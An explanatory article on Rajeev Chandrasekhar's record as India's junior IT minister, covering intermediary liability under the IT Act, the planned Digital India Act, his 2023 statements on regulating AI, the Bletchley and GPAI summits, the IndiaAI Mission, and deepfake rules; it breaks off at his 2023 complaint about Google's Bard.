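# Rajeev Chandrasekhar and India's shifting stance on regulating AI

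## Who is Rajeev Chandrasekhar, and what legal powers over AI did his ministry have?

Rajeev Chandrasekhar (born 1964) is an Indian politician and former telecoms entrepreneur. From July 2021 to June 2024 he was Minister of State, a junior minister, at the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which writes India's rules for online services. ChatGPT came out in the middle of his term, and he did much of the work of explaining to the public whether India would regulate AI. India had no AI statute, but the ministry could use the Information Technology Act of 2000 (IT Act) and a set of rules under it, and it could write letters to companies.

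### Career

Chandrasekhar studied electrical engineering at the Manipal Institute of Technology and in 1988 earned a master's degree in computer science at the Illinois Institute of Technology in Chicago. Back in India, he joined the BPL Group in 1991 and in 1994 founded BPL Mobile, which became one of the country's major mobile operators. In 2005 he sold his 64 per cent stake in BPL Communications for $1.1 billion and set up Jupiter Capital, an investment firm with holdings in technology and media.

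He entered the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of parliament, in 2006 as an independent member for Karnataka. In 2018 he joined Prime Minister Narendra Modi's party, the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP). He later sat on the joint committee that examined the 2019 data protection bill. Modi brought him into government in July 2021 and also gave him a second junior post, covering skills and entrepreneurship. At the 2024 general election he stood for the lower house in Thiruvananthapuram, the capital of Kerala, and lost to Shashi Tharoor by 16,077 votes. He left office that June. He has led the BJP in Kerala since March 2025 and has sat in the state's legislature since May 2026.

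### What a Minister of State can decide

Chandrasekhar was a Minister of State under a cabinet minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw. He handled the subjects assigned to him and had no regular seat in the cabinet. Unlike some Ministers of State, he did not have "independent charge" of a ministry, which would have let him run it. The IT Act gives no powers to either minister personally. Section 87 lets "the Central Government" make rules, which a civil servant signs. The signatory on the draft attached to MeitY's *Inviting feedback/comments of stakeholders on the Draft amendments* (2026) is a joint secretary.

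Chandrasekhar could run consultations, oversee drafting and speak for the ministry, but he could not commit the government to a bill. *Proposed Digital India Act, 2023* (2023), the ministry's slides on replacing the IT Act, lists "MOS", the Minister of State, first in the drafting team, ahead of the officials and two outside experts. The plan also includes a later note to the cabinet, which was Vaishnaw's responsibility. Chandrasekhar's remarks on AI are therefore good evidence of the ministry's thinking, but weaker evidence of what the government had decided.

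### The law, by way of one video

If a user uploads a video that falsely accuses a named doctor of selling fake medicines, the doctor can sue the uploader and file a criminal complaint, because defamation is a crime in India. The IT Act determines whether the doctor can also take legal action against the platform.

The platform will reply that it is an intermediary. *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content*, a briefing by the law firm Freshfields, defines an intermediary as anyone who receives, stores or sends material for someone else. Under section 79, the safe harbour, an intermediary "shall not be liable for any third party information" that it hosts, according to the text in UNODC's *Base de données sur la législation*, a United Nations collection of statutes. To qualify, it must not start the transmission, choose who receives it or alter what it contains, and it must exercise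 the due diligence that the government prescribes. Under a further clause, reproduced on itlaw.in, the platform loses this protection if it has "actual knowledge" of unlawful material, or a government notice about it, and fails to remove it quickly. Since 2015 the Supreme Court has read "actual knowledge" to mean a court order, so an email from the doctor does not remove the protection.

The due diligence is in MeitY's *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021* (2021), the IT Rules for short. Rule 3(1)(b) obliges a platform to tell its users what they may not post, and to make reasonable efforts to keep it off the service. As the rule stood in April 2023, the list took in:

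- material the user has no right to, and infringements of copyright, patents or trademarks;
- obscene material, invasions of privacy, harassment on the basis of gender, and anything harmful to children;
- deliberate misinformation, and the impersonation of another person;
- threats to India's security or to public order;
- malware, and certain online games;
- anything that breaks any other law in force.

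The list also used to include the word "defamatory". The government removed it in October 2022 and left that judgment to the courts. The doctor's video now falls under the last item, and a cautious platform can wait for a judge to rule. A faked video of the doctor confessing would be an easier case, since the list explicitly includes impersonation. If the platform's own complaints desk doesn't resolve the complaint, the doctor can appeal to one of three Grievance Appellate Committees. Their online portal opened on 1 March 2023, and The Hindu counted seventeen appeals in roughly its first week.

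A platform that ignores the rule risks losing its safe harbour. ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* (2026) says that a platform that loses it becomes liable for all the content on its systems. That is the worst case, and a court would still have to find this particular video defamatory. But a company that hosts millions of uploads has good reason to comply.

### Statutes, rules and advisories

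If the ministry wanted such videos removed within a day, Parliament could amend the IT Act, which takes a bill and a vote in both houses. The government could instead amend the IT Rules by publishing a notification in the official gazette, though it must then lay the new rules before Parliament for thirty days, as SFLC.in, a digital-rights group in Delhi, points out. The ministry could also send the platforms an advisory as soon as it decided to act.

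An advisory is a letter from the ministry, and a company that ignores one breaks the rules if the letter restates a duty they already contain. If the advisory adds a new requirement, its legal force is doubtful. According to ThePrint, until 2026 no rule explicitly tied safe harbour to obeying advisories, and platforms could contest them or delay complying without a defined legal penalty. This doubt applied to the March 2024 advisory, in which the ministry told companies to get permission before releasing certain AI models.

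MeitY has since tried to make the letters binding. Its draft Rule 3(4), put out for comment on 30 March 2026, would require an intermediary to "comply with and give effect to" any advisory, clarification, guideline or code of practice that the ministry issues under this part of the rules. Compliance would be part of the due diligence on which safe harbour depends. Each such document would have to be in writing, name its legal basis, state whom it covers and stay consistent with the Act. MeitY called the amendments "clarificatory and procedural in nature". That is hard to accept, because a company could argue with the letters before, and under the amendments its legal protection would depend on following them. Human Rights Watch's *India Proposed Rules to Expand Online Censorship* (2026) objected that executive guidance would take the place of a court order or a government notification, and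 SFLC.in objected that advisories never go before Parliament. In August an official told Hindustan Times that the ministry might bring this rule into force separately from the rest of the package (*MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances*, 2026).

### Where AI fits, and where it does not

If a user makes the doctor's video with an AI tool and posts it, the analysis above still applies, because the platform is hosting somebody else's material. The case is different if a chatbot, asked about the doctor, writes the accusation itself. Section 79 protects "third party information", but the company's own model wrote the accusation. A lawyer interviewed for *India’s Advance on AI Regulation* (Mohanty and Sahu, 2024) thought the Act's definitions were "being stretched too thin" when applied to AI systems.

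The government has not settled whether a generative AI service counts as an intermediary. In July 2026 it told Parliament that this depends on what the service does, as ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026) reported. If a chatbot is an intermediary, its maker must follow the IT Rules and can claim safe harbour. Otherwise, the maker has neither those duties nor that protection. Chandrasekhar's ministry therefore had strong powers over the platforms where AI-made content circulates but weak powers over the models. Nothing in the IT Act let MeitY license a model or demand tests before its release.

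### The minister as petitioner

In 2013, ten years before he spoke for these rules, Chandrasekhar petitioned the Supreme Court to strike down the previous set while he was a member of parliament. WILMap's *Supreme Court, Rajeev Chandrasekhar (pending)*, an entry in a Stanford database on intermediary liability, records the challenge, and SFLC.in's *Rajeev Chandrashekhar v. Union of India* summarises the petition.

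The first of its two targets was Section 66A of the IT Act, which made it a crime to send "grossly offensive" or annoying messages online. Chandrasekhar argued that the section's terms were vague and undefined, that it went well beyond the "reasonable restrictions" on speech that the constitution allows, and that it punished people for saying online what they could lawfully say elsewhere. He also argued that fear of prosecution would make users censor themselves.

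He also challenged the intermediary rules of 2011, whose list of forbidden content was the forerunner of Rule 3(1)(b). He called the list arbitrary and overly broad, and objected that it made private companies judge what was objectionable. He argued that the rules went beyond the Act because they exposed platforms to prosecution for hosting content, even though section 79 protected them from this. He considered the 36-hour deadline for taking content down unworkable for services handling huge volumes of data, and objected that the accused user got no hearing. He said the duties to preserve records and assist government agencies breached privacy. He also asked for a declaration that nobody could prosecute an intermediary for criminal defamation over what its users post, which would have covered the doctor's video.

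The court decided his petition together with several others in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* in March 2015 (Madhya Pradesh High Court, 2019). He won on section 66A, which the judges struck down. In October 2022 the Supreme Court of India (2022) still had to direct that publications quoting the section tell readers it is unconstitutional. He partly succeeded on the 2011 rules. The judges let them stand but narrowed the takedown duty, so that it required a court order or a government notice rather than just a complaint.

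Chandrasekhar partly reversed his position as minister, relying on a list just as broad as the one he had attacked. The 2021 rules also kept the 36-hour limit, though it now ran only from the order or notice. After he left, the ministry made the limit much stricter, cutting it to three hours in February 2026, according to Human Rights Watch.

### "Open, safe, trusted and accountable"

Chandrasekhar regularly said the goal of this regulation was an "open, safe and trusted, and accountable" internet. It is unclear whether he coined the phrase. The ministry used it in the title of its announcement of amendments to the IT Rules, which Vikaspedia's *Government notifies Amendments to the Information Technology Rules 2021* reprints. The ministry was still using nearly the same words after he left, in the opening of its March 2026 notice. The March 2023 slides contain the fullest explanation of what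 the phrase meant.

"Open" was mostly about market power. It covered choice, competition, fair access for start-ups, and regulation of dominant advertising platforms and app stores. "Safe and trusted" covered harms to users, such as revenge porn, defamation, cyber-bullying and doxing (publishing someone's private details). It also included age limits on addictive services, a ban on tracking children for advertisements, and a right against automated decision-making. "Accountable" meant a way to appeal, penalties that deter, published information about how algorithms work, periodic risk assessments, and platforms respecting users' constitutional rights.

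Extending the formula to AI required no new principle, because the slides already placed AI under each term. AI appears under "open" as an innovation to safeguard, under "safe and trusted" as a possible danger, and under "accountable" as a tool that companies must use ethically. The formula is flexible, but it leaves open whether to regulate AI. A minister could cite it in favour of leaving AI alone or of regulating it, and Chandrasekhar did both. In June 2023, for example, he promised to regulate AI through the prism of user harm.

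### The Digital India Act

Chandrasekhar presented the slides in Bengaluru on 9 March 2023, for a law that would have replaced the IT Act. He argued that the Act was written when India had 5.5 million people online and one type of intermediary, but that it now had 850 million users and many types, including AI services. The annex to *Proposed Digital India Act, 2023* lists the Act's faults: little on users' rights, no separate treatment of harmful and illegal content, no means of assessing high-risk automated decisions, and no single regulator.

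Chandrasekhar openly doubted the need for safe harbour. He said in Bengaluru that it had been based on the idea that platforms had no control over what others posted. "Is that safe harbour required?" he asked, according to Lokmat Times' *Centre relooks at 'safe harbour' provision for internet intermediaries in digital era* (2023). The same question appeared on a slide that proposed separate rules for each class of intermediary. As a petitioner in 2013, he had wanted safe harbour strengthened. He explained in The Hindu that platforms had "morphed" into functionally different businesses that needed different guardrails. He still held that no platform may violate fundamental speech rights, but now added that weaponised disinformation was not free speech.

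The blueprint covered AI in a single bullet point, which promised the "definition and regulation of hi-risk AI systems" through a legal and institutional framework for testing quality. The bullet point also mentioned algorithmic accountability, checks for security vulnerabilities, and scrutiny of AI in ad-targeting and content moderation. It did not define high risk or name a body to do the testing.

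The timetable soon slipped. In March Chandrasekhar declined to give a date for the bill and said that if consultation took another five months, "so be it". In May he told a meeting in Mumbai to expect a first draft by the first week of June. "We are not going to regulate AI but we will create guardrails," he said there, according to Greater Kashmir, adding that part of this Act would deal with the threats from high-risk AI, rather than a separate law. No draft was published in June. By December, Outlook Business' *Digital India Act Unlikely To Be In Place Before Next General Election* reported him as saying that the draft was ready but that there was too little time to consult on it before the 2024 vote.

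Then he lost his seat in government, which left the bill without its main advocate. Mohanty and Sahu reported that by November 2024 the ministry was considering amending the IT Act as the quicker route. In a legal guide in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, Mandal and Rishikaa (2025) wrote that no draft of the Digital India Act had ever circulated.

Vaishnaw has revived the argument behind it. Rediff's *India May Need New Legal Framework For AI, Says Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw* (2026) reported that he said in June 2026 that India might need a new legal framework for AI because the existing IT law predates it. On 8 October he promised a consultation paper within a month. The paper had not appeared by 6 December, when Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported the ministry's explanation. The IT Act of 2000 was still in force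 at that point.

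## How did he propose both to regulate and to promote AI?

Chandrasekhar wanted the state to act against AI where it harmed people and to spend public money on building more of it. Commentators who treated these aims as conflicting concluded in 2023 that India had changed its position.

### The statements of April to June 2023

On 5 April 2023 the government told the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, that it was "not considering bringing a law or regulating the growth" of AI. About nine weeks later, on 9 June, Chandrasekhar announced that the government would regulate AI, which looks like a reversal.

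Vaishnaw made the April statement in a written reply, which Deccan Herald reported. Chandrasekhar answered a separate question about ChatGPT that day, saying that such models had made "significant strides" but still had many challenges. In his reply, Vaishnaw acknowledged the risks of bias in decision-making, breaches of privacy, opaque systems and doubt over who is responsible when AI causes harm. He offered standards and best practice to address them. He also described AIRAWAT, a trial computing platform for AI research with a capacity of 200 petaflops (200 million billion calculations a second).

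Chandrasekhar himself spoke against regulation at the Mumbai consultation on the planned Digital India Act, held on a Tuesday in late May, probably the 23rd. According to Businessworld, he said that he wasn't a "big fan" of regulating emerging technologies and that the government would regulate AI only on the basis of user harm. He promised not to ban anything "in the innovation space, unless it is linked with user harm". The central bank and the securities regulator could add safeguards for their own industries.

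At this same meeting, he promised guardrails instead of regulation. Yet Magzter's *New Tech to Face Regulation Wall in User Harm Cases* quotes him there as saying "We intend to regulate AI through the prism of user harm". He seems to have used "regulate" to mean controlling the technology in one case and policing its effects on people in the other.

On 9 June, at an event to celebrate nine years of Modi's government, he repeated the formula with less reluctance. Udayavani's *Govt will regulate AI, other tech from perspective of harm* (2023) reports that he called it "a new philosophy" that began in 2014, the year Modi took office, and that protects "digital nagriks", or digital citizens. He said platforms operating in India "will mitigate user harm". He did not single AI out, and in Lokmat Times' *Will regulate AI and ensure it doesn't harm digital citizens* (2023) he promised to regulate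 it "as we regulate Web 3 or any emerging technologies".

### Was it a U-turn?

Anurag Mehra, who teaches engineering and policy at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, thought so. In *India Can Afford to Wait and Watch Before Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Mehra (2023) wrote that India had "swung between extremes", and presented the June remark as Chandrasekhar's explanation of the U-turn. Mohanty and Sahu were milder in their study for the Carnegie Endowment, writing that the government had "oscillated" since 2022 between a hands-off approach and an interventionist one, and that this had caused some confusion.

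By June, Chandrasekhar had been saying much the same thing about regulating AI for three months, so the dates don't support a U-turn by him personally. On 9 March, almost a month before Vaishnaw's reply, he presented the Digital India Act slides, which included a promise to regulate high-risk AI. In May he used the user-harm formula in the same speech as the "big fan" remark. He doesn't mention any change of policy in the words Mehra quotes.

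The other reading is that a government can decline to regulate AI's growth and still regulate its harms. This fits Vaishnaw's statement if the emphasis is on "growth". But his statement can also mean that the government was considering no law on AI at all. In that sense it was wrong when he made it, because his own ministry was planning a bill with a clause on AI.

The distinction is also less clear in practice than the car example makes it seem. Safety rules for cars include crash tests, which happen before anyone has been hurt and add to the cost of every new model. The March slides proposed tests for high-risk AI too, and a company that has to pass one before launch would reasonably say the government is regulating its growth. Chandrasekhar never explained at these events whether "user harm" meant actual or potential harm, and most of the argument over regulating AI depends on that difference.

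So the compatible reading is the better account of what he said in the spring of 2023, though it keeps his position consistent by leaving it vague. Mehra agreed with the substance, calling a risk-based, no-harm approach the right one. He advised the government to list the specific damage AI might do in India and deal with it through existing agencies or narrow new rules.

### Jobs

Chandrasekhar also used the June event to calm fears about employment. He said AI would not threaten jobs in the next few years but might after five to seven, between 2028 and 2030. Mehra quotes him as saying that current AI was "task-oriented" and "cannot reason or use logic", whereas most jobs need both. He conceded that AI might be able to do this within a few years.

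Mehra objected that much work in India consists of routine, fairly low-skill tasks, which a machine can take over without much reasoning. This is a good objection, because India has many workers with jobs like that, such as call-centre workers who read answers from a script.

Chandrasekhar's reason for expecting AI job losses to come later became outdated before his forecast period ended. EKA-1, a model from his own government's programme released in November 2026, is built for mathematics, code and reasoning. This doesn't prove that the job losses have followed. The user-harm test doesn't cover such losses either, because a clerk can lose a job to a chatbot without ever having used one.

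### Bletchley Park

On 1 November 2023 Chandrasekhar spoke for India at the opening session of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. The British government had called the meeting to find next steps for the safe development of "frontier AI", according to its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The term covers general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable existing ones.

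He began with economics. In Daily Excelsior's *Must avert toxicity of social media for AI to represent goodness*, he put the digital economy at about 11 per cent of India's output, up from about 4.5 per cent, with a target of 20 per cent by 2025-26. He called AI a "kinetic enabler" of that growth, apparently meaning that it would speed up growth already under way.

He then said governments had learned from social media over 10 to 15 years that "by allowing innovation to get ahead of regulation" they had opened themselves to toxicity, misinformation and weaponisation. He argued that they should not repeat this with AI. He wanted a new framework in which platforms would be accountable for harm to users, whether AI or the wider internet caused it.

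This argument differs from the one he made in Mumbai, where he was no fan of regulating new technology and would step in only where users suffered. That position lets innovation go first, and at Bletchley he said that letting it go first had been the mistake. If Chandrasekhar's position changed at all in 2023, the evidence is in this speech, not the June one. His remedy was still to make platforms accountable, and the published reports of the speech do not mention him asking for licences or for tests before release.

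He also objected to a popular slogan. ThePrint's *India looks at AI with prism of openness, safety, trust and accountability* (2023) quotes him as saying he didn't understand phrases like "AI for good". "Is there an AI for bad?" he asked. He argued that technology should always serve people, so nobody should need to specify it. But the declaration that India endorsed that day used similar language, referring to AI "to be used for good and for all", and the next day he himself praised "the principle of using AI for the greater good".

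Chandrasekhar credited Modi with the view that a coalition of nations should shape the rules for technology, because a framework set by one or two countries would not last. TICE News (2023) reported that he called for an international consensus on the do's and don'ts of AI so that governments would not have to catch up.

On 2 November he took part in two ministerial sessions. One was on building a shared understanding of frontier risks. In the other, on sharing AI's opportunities, he talked about better public services. IndiaAI (2023), the government's AI portal, also lists meetings with ministers from Britain, Australia, the Netherlands and Ireland. He and the British minister, Viscount Camrose, discussed user harm from AI and pledged to make progress on it in the following months. He talked with Australia's Ed Husic about training, semiconductors and cybersecurity.

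### The risks he named and the risks on the agenda

India, along with 27 other countries and the European Union, signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. It warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether deliberate or accidental. The signatories were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also mentioned disinformation. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of these dangers and to develop risk-based policies at home, which could differ "based on national circumstances". The declaration imposed no specific legal duty and recommended a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach, so a government that preferred light regulation could easily sign it.

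The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises the summit's four first-day discussions of risk. The group on misuse concluded that models of GPT-4's class already made it slightly easier for unskilled attackers to mount cyberattacks or design biological and chemical weapons. Another group discussed sudden jumps in ability that developers fail to predict. The group on loss of control judged that current models posed no existential risk, but that nobody could rule this out for future ones, and it raised the possibility of pausing some development. The last group discussed damage to society, including crime, threats to online safety and disrupted elections.

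Nearly all of Chandrasekhar's examples belong in that last group. He was scheduled to join the discussion of misuse on the first day and to speak about disinformation and electoral security on the second. Reports of his plenary speech do not mention weapons, unexpected abilities or systems that escape human control.

That was a reasonable choice for an Indian minister six months before a general election. Doctored videos were already reaching hundreds of millions of voters' phones, while no Indian company was training a frontier model. But his test of user harm works only when there is an identifiable victim and a platform that can remove the cause. If someone uses a model to help make a pathogen, most of the victims will never have used the model, and taking down its answer afterwards won't help them. The only useful time to act is before the model is released, so the Bletchley Declaration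 puts a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety testing on frontier developers. Chandrasekhar endorsed that sentence on India's behalf, although no Indian law could enforce it.

### GPAI and the New Delhi declaration

At Bletchley he invited the other governments to New Delhi in December 2023 for the summit of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), a group of 29 members that follows the AI principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich economies. He spoke of India "in its capacity as the chair" of the group, though GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023) names Japan as lead chair for 2023 and India as incoming support chair and then lead chair for 2024.

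Ministers approved the declaration on 13 December. They committed to advancing safe and trustworthy AI within their own countries through regulations, policies and standards, "as appropriate". The concerns they listed were misinformation, unemployment, unfair or opaque systems, threats to intellectual property and personal data, and threats to human rights and democratic values. The list omits cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, so the document is much closer to Chandrasekhar's idea of AI risk than the Bletchley declaration is. The exception is unemployment, which he had called a distant problem in June.

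India's own contribution is in the passage on resources, where members supported its plan to use its year as chair for projects that widen access to computing power, datasets, algorithms and testbeds. They also made AI for sustainable farming a new priority and promised to recruit more low- and middle-income countries. This was a diplomatic success for India, which has far more farmers and far fewer AI processors than most of the group's richer members, but the wording does not commit anyone to provide processors.

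Chandrasekhar made larger claims for the declaration. Rediff's *Global Partnership on AI Adopts New Delhi Declaration* (2023), an account of his briefing, describes it as a unanimous commitment that would "drive a global governance framework for safe and trusted AI" and seek to make AI's benefits available to every country, including the Global South. The text includes the aim of wider access but no global governance framework. It contains only an offer to support the development of "risk management frameworks and governance mechanisms", without naming a body to run them or setting a date.

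The ministers had also promised to strengthen GPAI's "independent and unique identity". Within a year, the group entered an integrated partnership with the OECD that gave the members of both equal standing under the GPAI name, according to GPAI's Belgrade declaration (2024).

### The IndiaAI Mission

India asked other countries for access to computing and also set out to buy its own. On 7 March 2024 the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, with a budget of Rs 10,371.92 crore (about $1.25 billion at the time) over five years. The ministry issued its advisory on AI models in the same fortnight.

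The largest promise was a public stock of at least 10,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models. Private companies would supply them, and the state would subsidise their use by start-ups and researchers. The Mission would also pay for Indian foundation models, which are large general models that other developers can adapt. The rest of the money was for public datasets, applications for government departments, training, finance for start-ups, and "Safe & Trusted AI". The safety part was voluntary and, according to PMIndia's *Cabinet Approves Ambitious IndiaAI Mission to Strengthen the AI Innovation Ecosystem*, consisted of safety tools, guidelines and self-assessment checklists for developers.

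The economic case was that a start-up in Hyderabad that wants to train a model in Telugu needs thousands of expensive chips before it has a customer, and private lenders are unlikely to finance them. If nobody in India can afford to train models, Indians will depend on foreign ones, built mainly for other markets. In its statement, the cabinet summed up the aim as "tech sovereignty".

Chandrasekhar made the case for AI in terms of growth. In February 2024 he promised to "exploit AI to its fullest" for the benefit of sectors including healthcare and agriculture, according to SMEStreet's *MoS Rajeev Chandrasekhar Addresses Mumbai Tech Week*. In a statement in the Press Information Bureau's *Cabinet Approves Over Rs 10,300 Crore for IndiaAI Mission* (2024), he again called AI the "kinetic enabler" of the digital economy and said the money would make India "a force shaping the future of AI".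 He also said the Mission would benefit Kerala, where he was about to stand for election and which he said had "missed the bus" on technology.

### What the Mission had delivered by late 2026

He left office three months after the approval, so Vaishnaw and the ministry's officials are mostly responsible for the results. They easily beat the target for processors. The first round of bidding alone brought in 18,693 GPUs, most of them Nvidia's H100, and by August 2026 the total had passed 38,000, according to Sahdev (2026) in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*. Users pay about Rs 65 (less than one US dollar) an hour for each GPU. The ministry was preparing to add 10,000 more in October.

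Demand for GPUs has not kept up with supply. "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now," a senior official said in Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). The government therefore planned to encourage its suppliers to sell spare capacity abroad at commercial rates. In the latest round it would also buy five years of GPU time in advance, which moves the risk of idle GPUs from the suppliers to the taxpayer.

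Official figures also support this. Vaishnaw told parliament that the Mission had approved 237 projects and 9.3 million GPU hours by July 2026, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). That averages about ten days of work for each of 38,000 processors. The true figure may be higher if the count omits the large blocks of time reserved for companies training foundation models.

The government has selected 20 proposals for Indian models, 12 large and eight small. ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) lists those launched by August, including two language models from the start-up Sarvam AI, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), a speech model from Gnani.AI, multilingual models from BharatGen and a video generator from Avataar AI. The government may also become a part-owner of Sarvam. Free Press Journal's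 *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reported that it was set to receive 1 to 2 per cent of the company in return for subsidised computing, at a valuation of $1.5 billion.

More models followed in November. EKA-1, from Soket Labs, covers English and all 22 languages listed in India's constitution. ZenteiQ's two Dhīr models are small enough to run offline on a phone, as IANS's *IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models* (2026) describes.

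The Chariot-1 models, released on 26 November, are the best argument for building models in India. AI models read text in fragments called tokens, and a system designed around English splits Indian scripts into many more tokens, which makes each sentence slower and more expensive to process. Chariot's engineers mapped 1,012 characters from 12 Indian scripts onto 350 shared letters. IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reports that Indian text then needs up to 2.5 times fewer tokens than with OpenAI's GPT tokeniser, and that performance in Indian languages rises by 5 to 8 per cent for the same amount of computing. Neither November announcement included scores against the leading American or Chinese models, so it is unclear how far behind them these systems are.

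Sahdev, writing in The Pioneer, thinks the money is going to the wrong place. He cites an estimate by Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution, a policy institute in Bengaluru, that computing takes more than 40 per cent of the budget. Sahdev argues that chips get cheaper every year without India's help and are nearly worthless within eight years, whereas nobody else will collect good data in India's hundreds of languages. The idle processors are evidence for his view. But the Mission's subsidised chips helped produce EKA-1 and Dhīr, whose makers could not have trained them in 2026 if they had waited until 2030 for cheaper chips. Spending on the first 10,000 GPUs looks easier to justify than spending on another 10,000.

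## How did he apply existing internet rules to deepfakes and to Google's Gemini?

Between November 2023 and February 2024, Chandrasekhar treated both deepfakes and answers from Google's chatbot Gemini as breaches of the IT Rules. The rules fitted deepfakes, which users upload to platforms, much better.

### The Rashmika Mandanna video

On 5 November 2023, a deepfake video of the film actor Rashmika Mandanna began to spread on social media, The Quint (2023) reported. The video put Mandanna's face on footage of Zara Patel, a British-Indian influencer, according to NDTV's *Rashmika Mandanna's deepfake goes viral, Rajeev Chandrasekhar posts digital rules* (2023). Delhi Police later arrested the person who made the video.

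Chandrasekhar responded on X the next day. He wrote that the IT Rules obliged platforms to ensure that no user posted misinformation, and to remove it within 36 hours if a user or the government reported it. In the same post, which ETV Bharat's *Damaging misinformation need to be dealt...* (2023) reproduces, he added that if a platform failed to do so, a victim could take it to court under the Indian Penal Code. He called deepfakes an "even more dangerous and damaging form of misinformation".

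The rules are milder than that. They require reasonable efforts, and a platform can make those and still miss a video. The deadline also depends on who complains, as Chandrasekhar explained three months later in a written answer to the upper house, MeitY's *Issue of Deepfakes in India* (2024). A platform had 36 hours to act on a court order or government notice, 24 hours if the complaint came from a person shown naked, impersonated or in a morphed image, and 72 hours for other complaints about prohibited content. So Mandanna could expect removal within a day of complaining, but a platform could take three days to act on a stranger's report of the same video.

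### The two advisories of 2023

On 7 November MeitY wrote to the large social media companies. It told them to make reasonable efforts to identify misinformation and deepfakes and to remove such content within 36 hours of its being reported, according to FinTech BizNews' *Govt’s advisory to social media intermediaries to remove deepfakes* (2023). Companies that failed to comply could lose their safe harbour. Campaign Asia gave the deadline as 24 hours. The rules contain both figures, so the two outlets probably cited different ones.

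Modi voiced concern about deepfakes that month, and Vaishnaw announced that the government would write regulations specifically for them. JURIST's *India government issues advisory to combat deepfakes on social media platforms* (2023) noted that no draft had appeared by late December. Meanwhile, Chandrasekhar relied on existing rules. He held two rounds of talks with the platforms, called Digital India Dialogues, and the ministry presented its second advisory, dated 26 December, as the outcome of those talks.

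This advisory went to all intermediaries. MeitY did not release the full letter, but its press release, reprinted in Vikaspedia's *MeitY issues advisory to all intermediaries to comply with existing IT rules*, quotes the central demand. Platforms had to tell users in clear language what Rule 3(1)(b) prohibits, at first registration and "at every instance of login and while uploading/sharing information onto the platform". They also had to warn users of the penalties under the Penal Code and the IT Act.

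According to Chandrasekhar's written answer, platforms also had to identify and remove misinformation and impersonation, including deepfakes, and let victims report them easily from inside the app. Their terms of service had to mention their obligation to report legal violations to the police. They had to obey the Grievance Appellate Committees and keep out advertisements for illegal loan and betting apps. He said the aim was "100% compliance".

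Most of this repeated or spelled out existing duties. The reminder at every login was closer to a new duty, since Rule 3(1)(b) does not mention logins. It was also a weak safeguard, because many people stay logged in on their phones for months, and someone who has taken the time to put an actor's face on another woman's body is unlikely to be deterred by a notice.

### The promised amendment

Chandrasekhar soon decided the advisory was not enough. On 11 January 2024 he met Meta, Google, ShareChat, Snap and Jio and told them the government would amend the IT Rules within seven to ten days, according to Hindustan Times' *Deepfake-related rules in 7-10 days*. Five days later he told a press conference that compliance had been "mixed". He again promised amended rules, in "the next 7-8 days", and Business Standard quoted him as saying they would be "much more specific" to misinformation and deepfakes.

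He did not keep the promise. On 9 February Pramod Tiwari, a member of the upper house, asked him whether the government planned a new policy on deepfakes or a change to the existing one. His answer described the advisory and the rules already in force, last amended in April 2023, but mentioned no forthcoming amendment. IAPP's *New Indian government plans on introducing amendment to DPDPA's IT rules* (2024) reported that by late April the change was planned for whichever government won the election. He left office in June.

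MeitY published a draft amendment in October 2025, notified the final version on 10 February 2026 and brought it into force on 20 February, two years after Chandrasekhar had said it was a week away. The amendment defines "synthetically generated information" as artificially created or altered audio or visual content that looks real. It exempts routine editing, accessibility improvements and good-faith educational use, according to Rediff's *Govt tightens rules on AI-generated content, deepfakes* (2026).

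| | Under Chandrasekhar | Since 20 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Removal after a court order or government notice | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| Removal after a complaint about nudity or impersonation | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Reminders to users | At registration, every login and every upload (advisory) | At least once every three months |
| Preventing unlawful fakes | Reasonable efforts | Automated tools or other technical measures |
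| Lawful AI-made content | No labelling duty in the published terms of the 2023 advisories | Clear label and traceable metadata |

Prokerala's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026) reports the parliamentary statement that gives the shorter deadlines. Bar and Bench's *Centre amends IT Rules to regulate AI-generated content, takedown timelines reduced* (2026) covers the quarterly reminder, and Outlook India's *Generative AI safe harbour status dependent on function* (2026) describes the duty to use technical measures.

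The government settled for much less than Chandrasekhar had demanded on reminders, but it went further on almost everything else. In 2023 he asked platforms to find and remove harmful fakes. The new rules also cover harmless ones, which must carry a label. That would affect Indian political parties, which used AI in the 2024 campaign to make lifelike videos of dead leaders, as Reuters Institute's *AI deepfakes, bad laws* describes. The three-hour limit also leaves platforms little time to ask whether an official's notice is justified. The definition would not have helped him with Gemini, because it covers only sound and pictures and Gemini's offending answer was text.

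### The complaint about Bard

Chandrasekhar first complained about a Google chatbot ten days after the Mandanna post. A user on X had asked Bard, as Gemini was then called, to summarise an article from OpIndia, a right-wing website. Bard declined and called the site a "biased and unreliable source", according to Swarajya. According to The Tribune, Chandrasekhar replied on 16 November 2023 that "search bias, algorithmic bias and AI models with bias" violated Rule 3(1)(b), and that users could file police complaints against such platforms.

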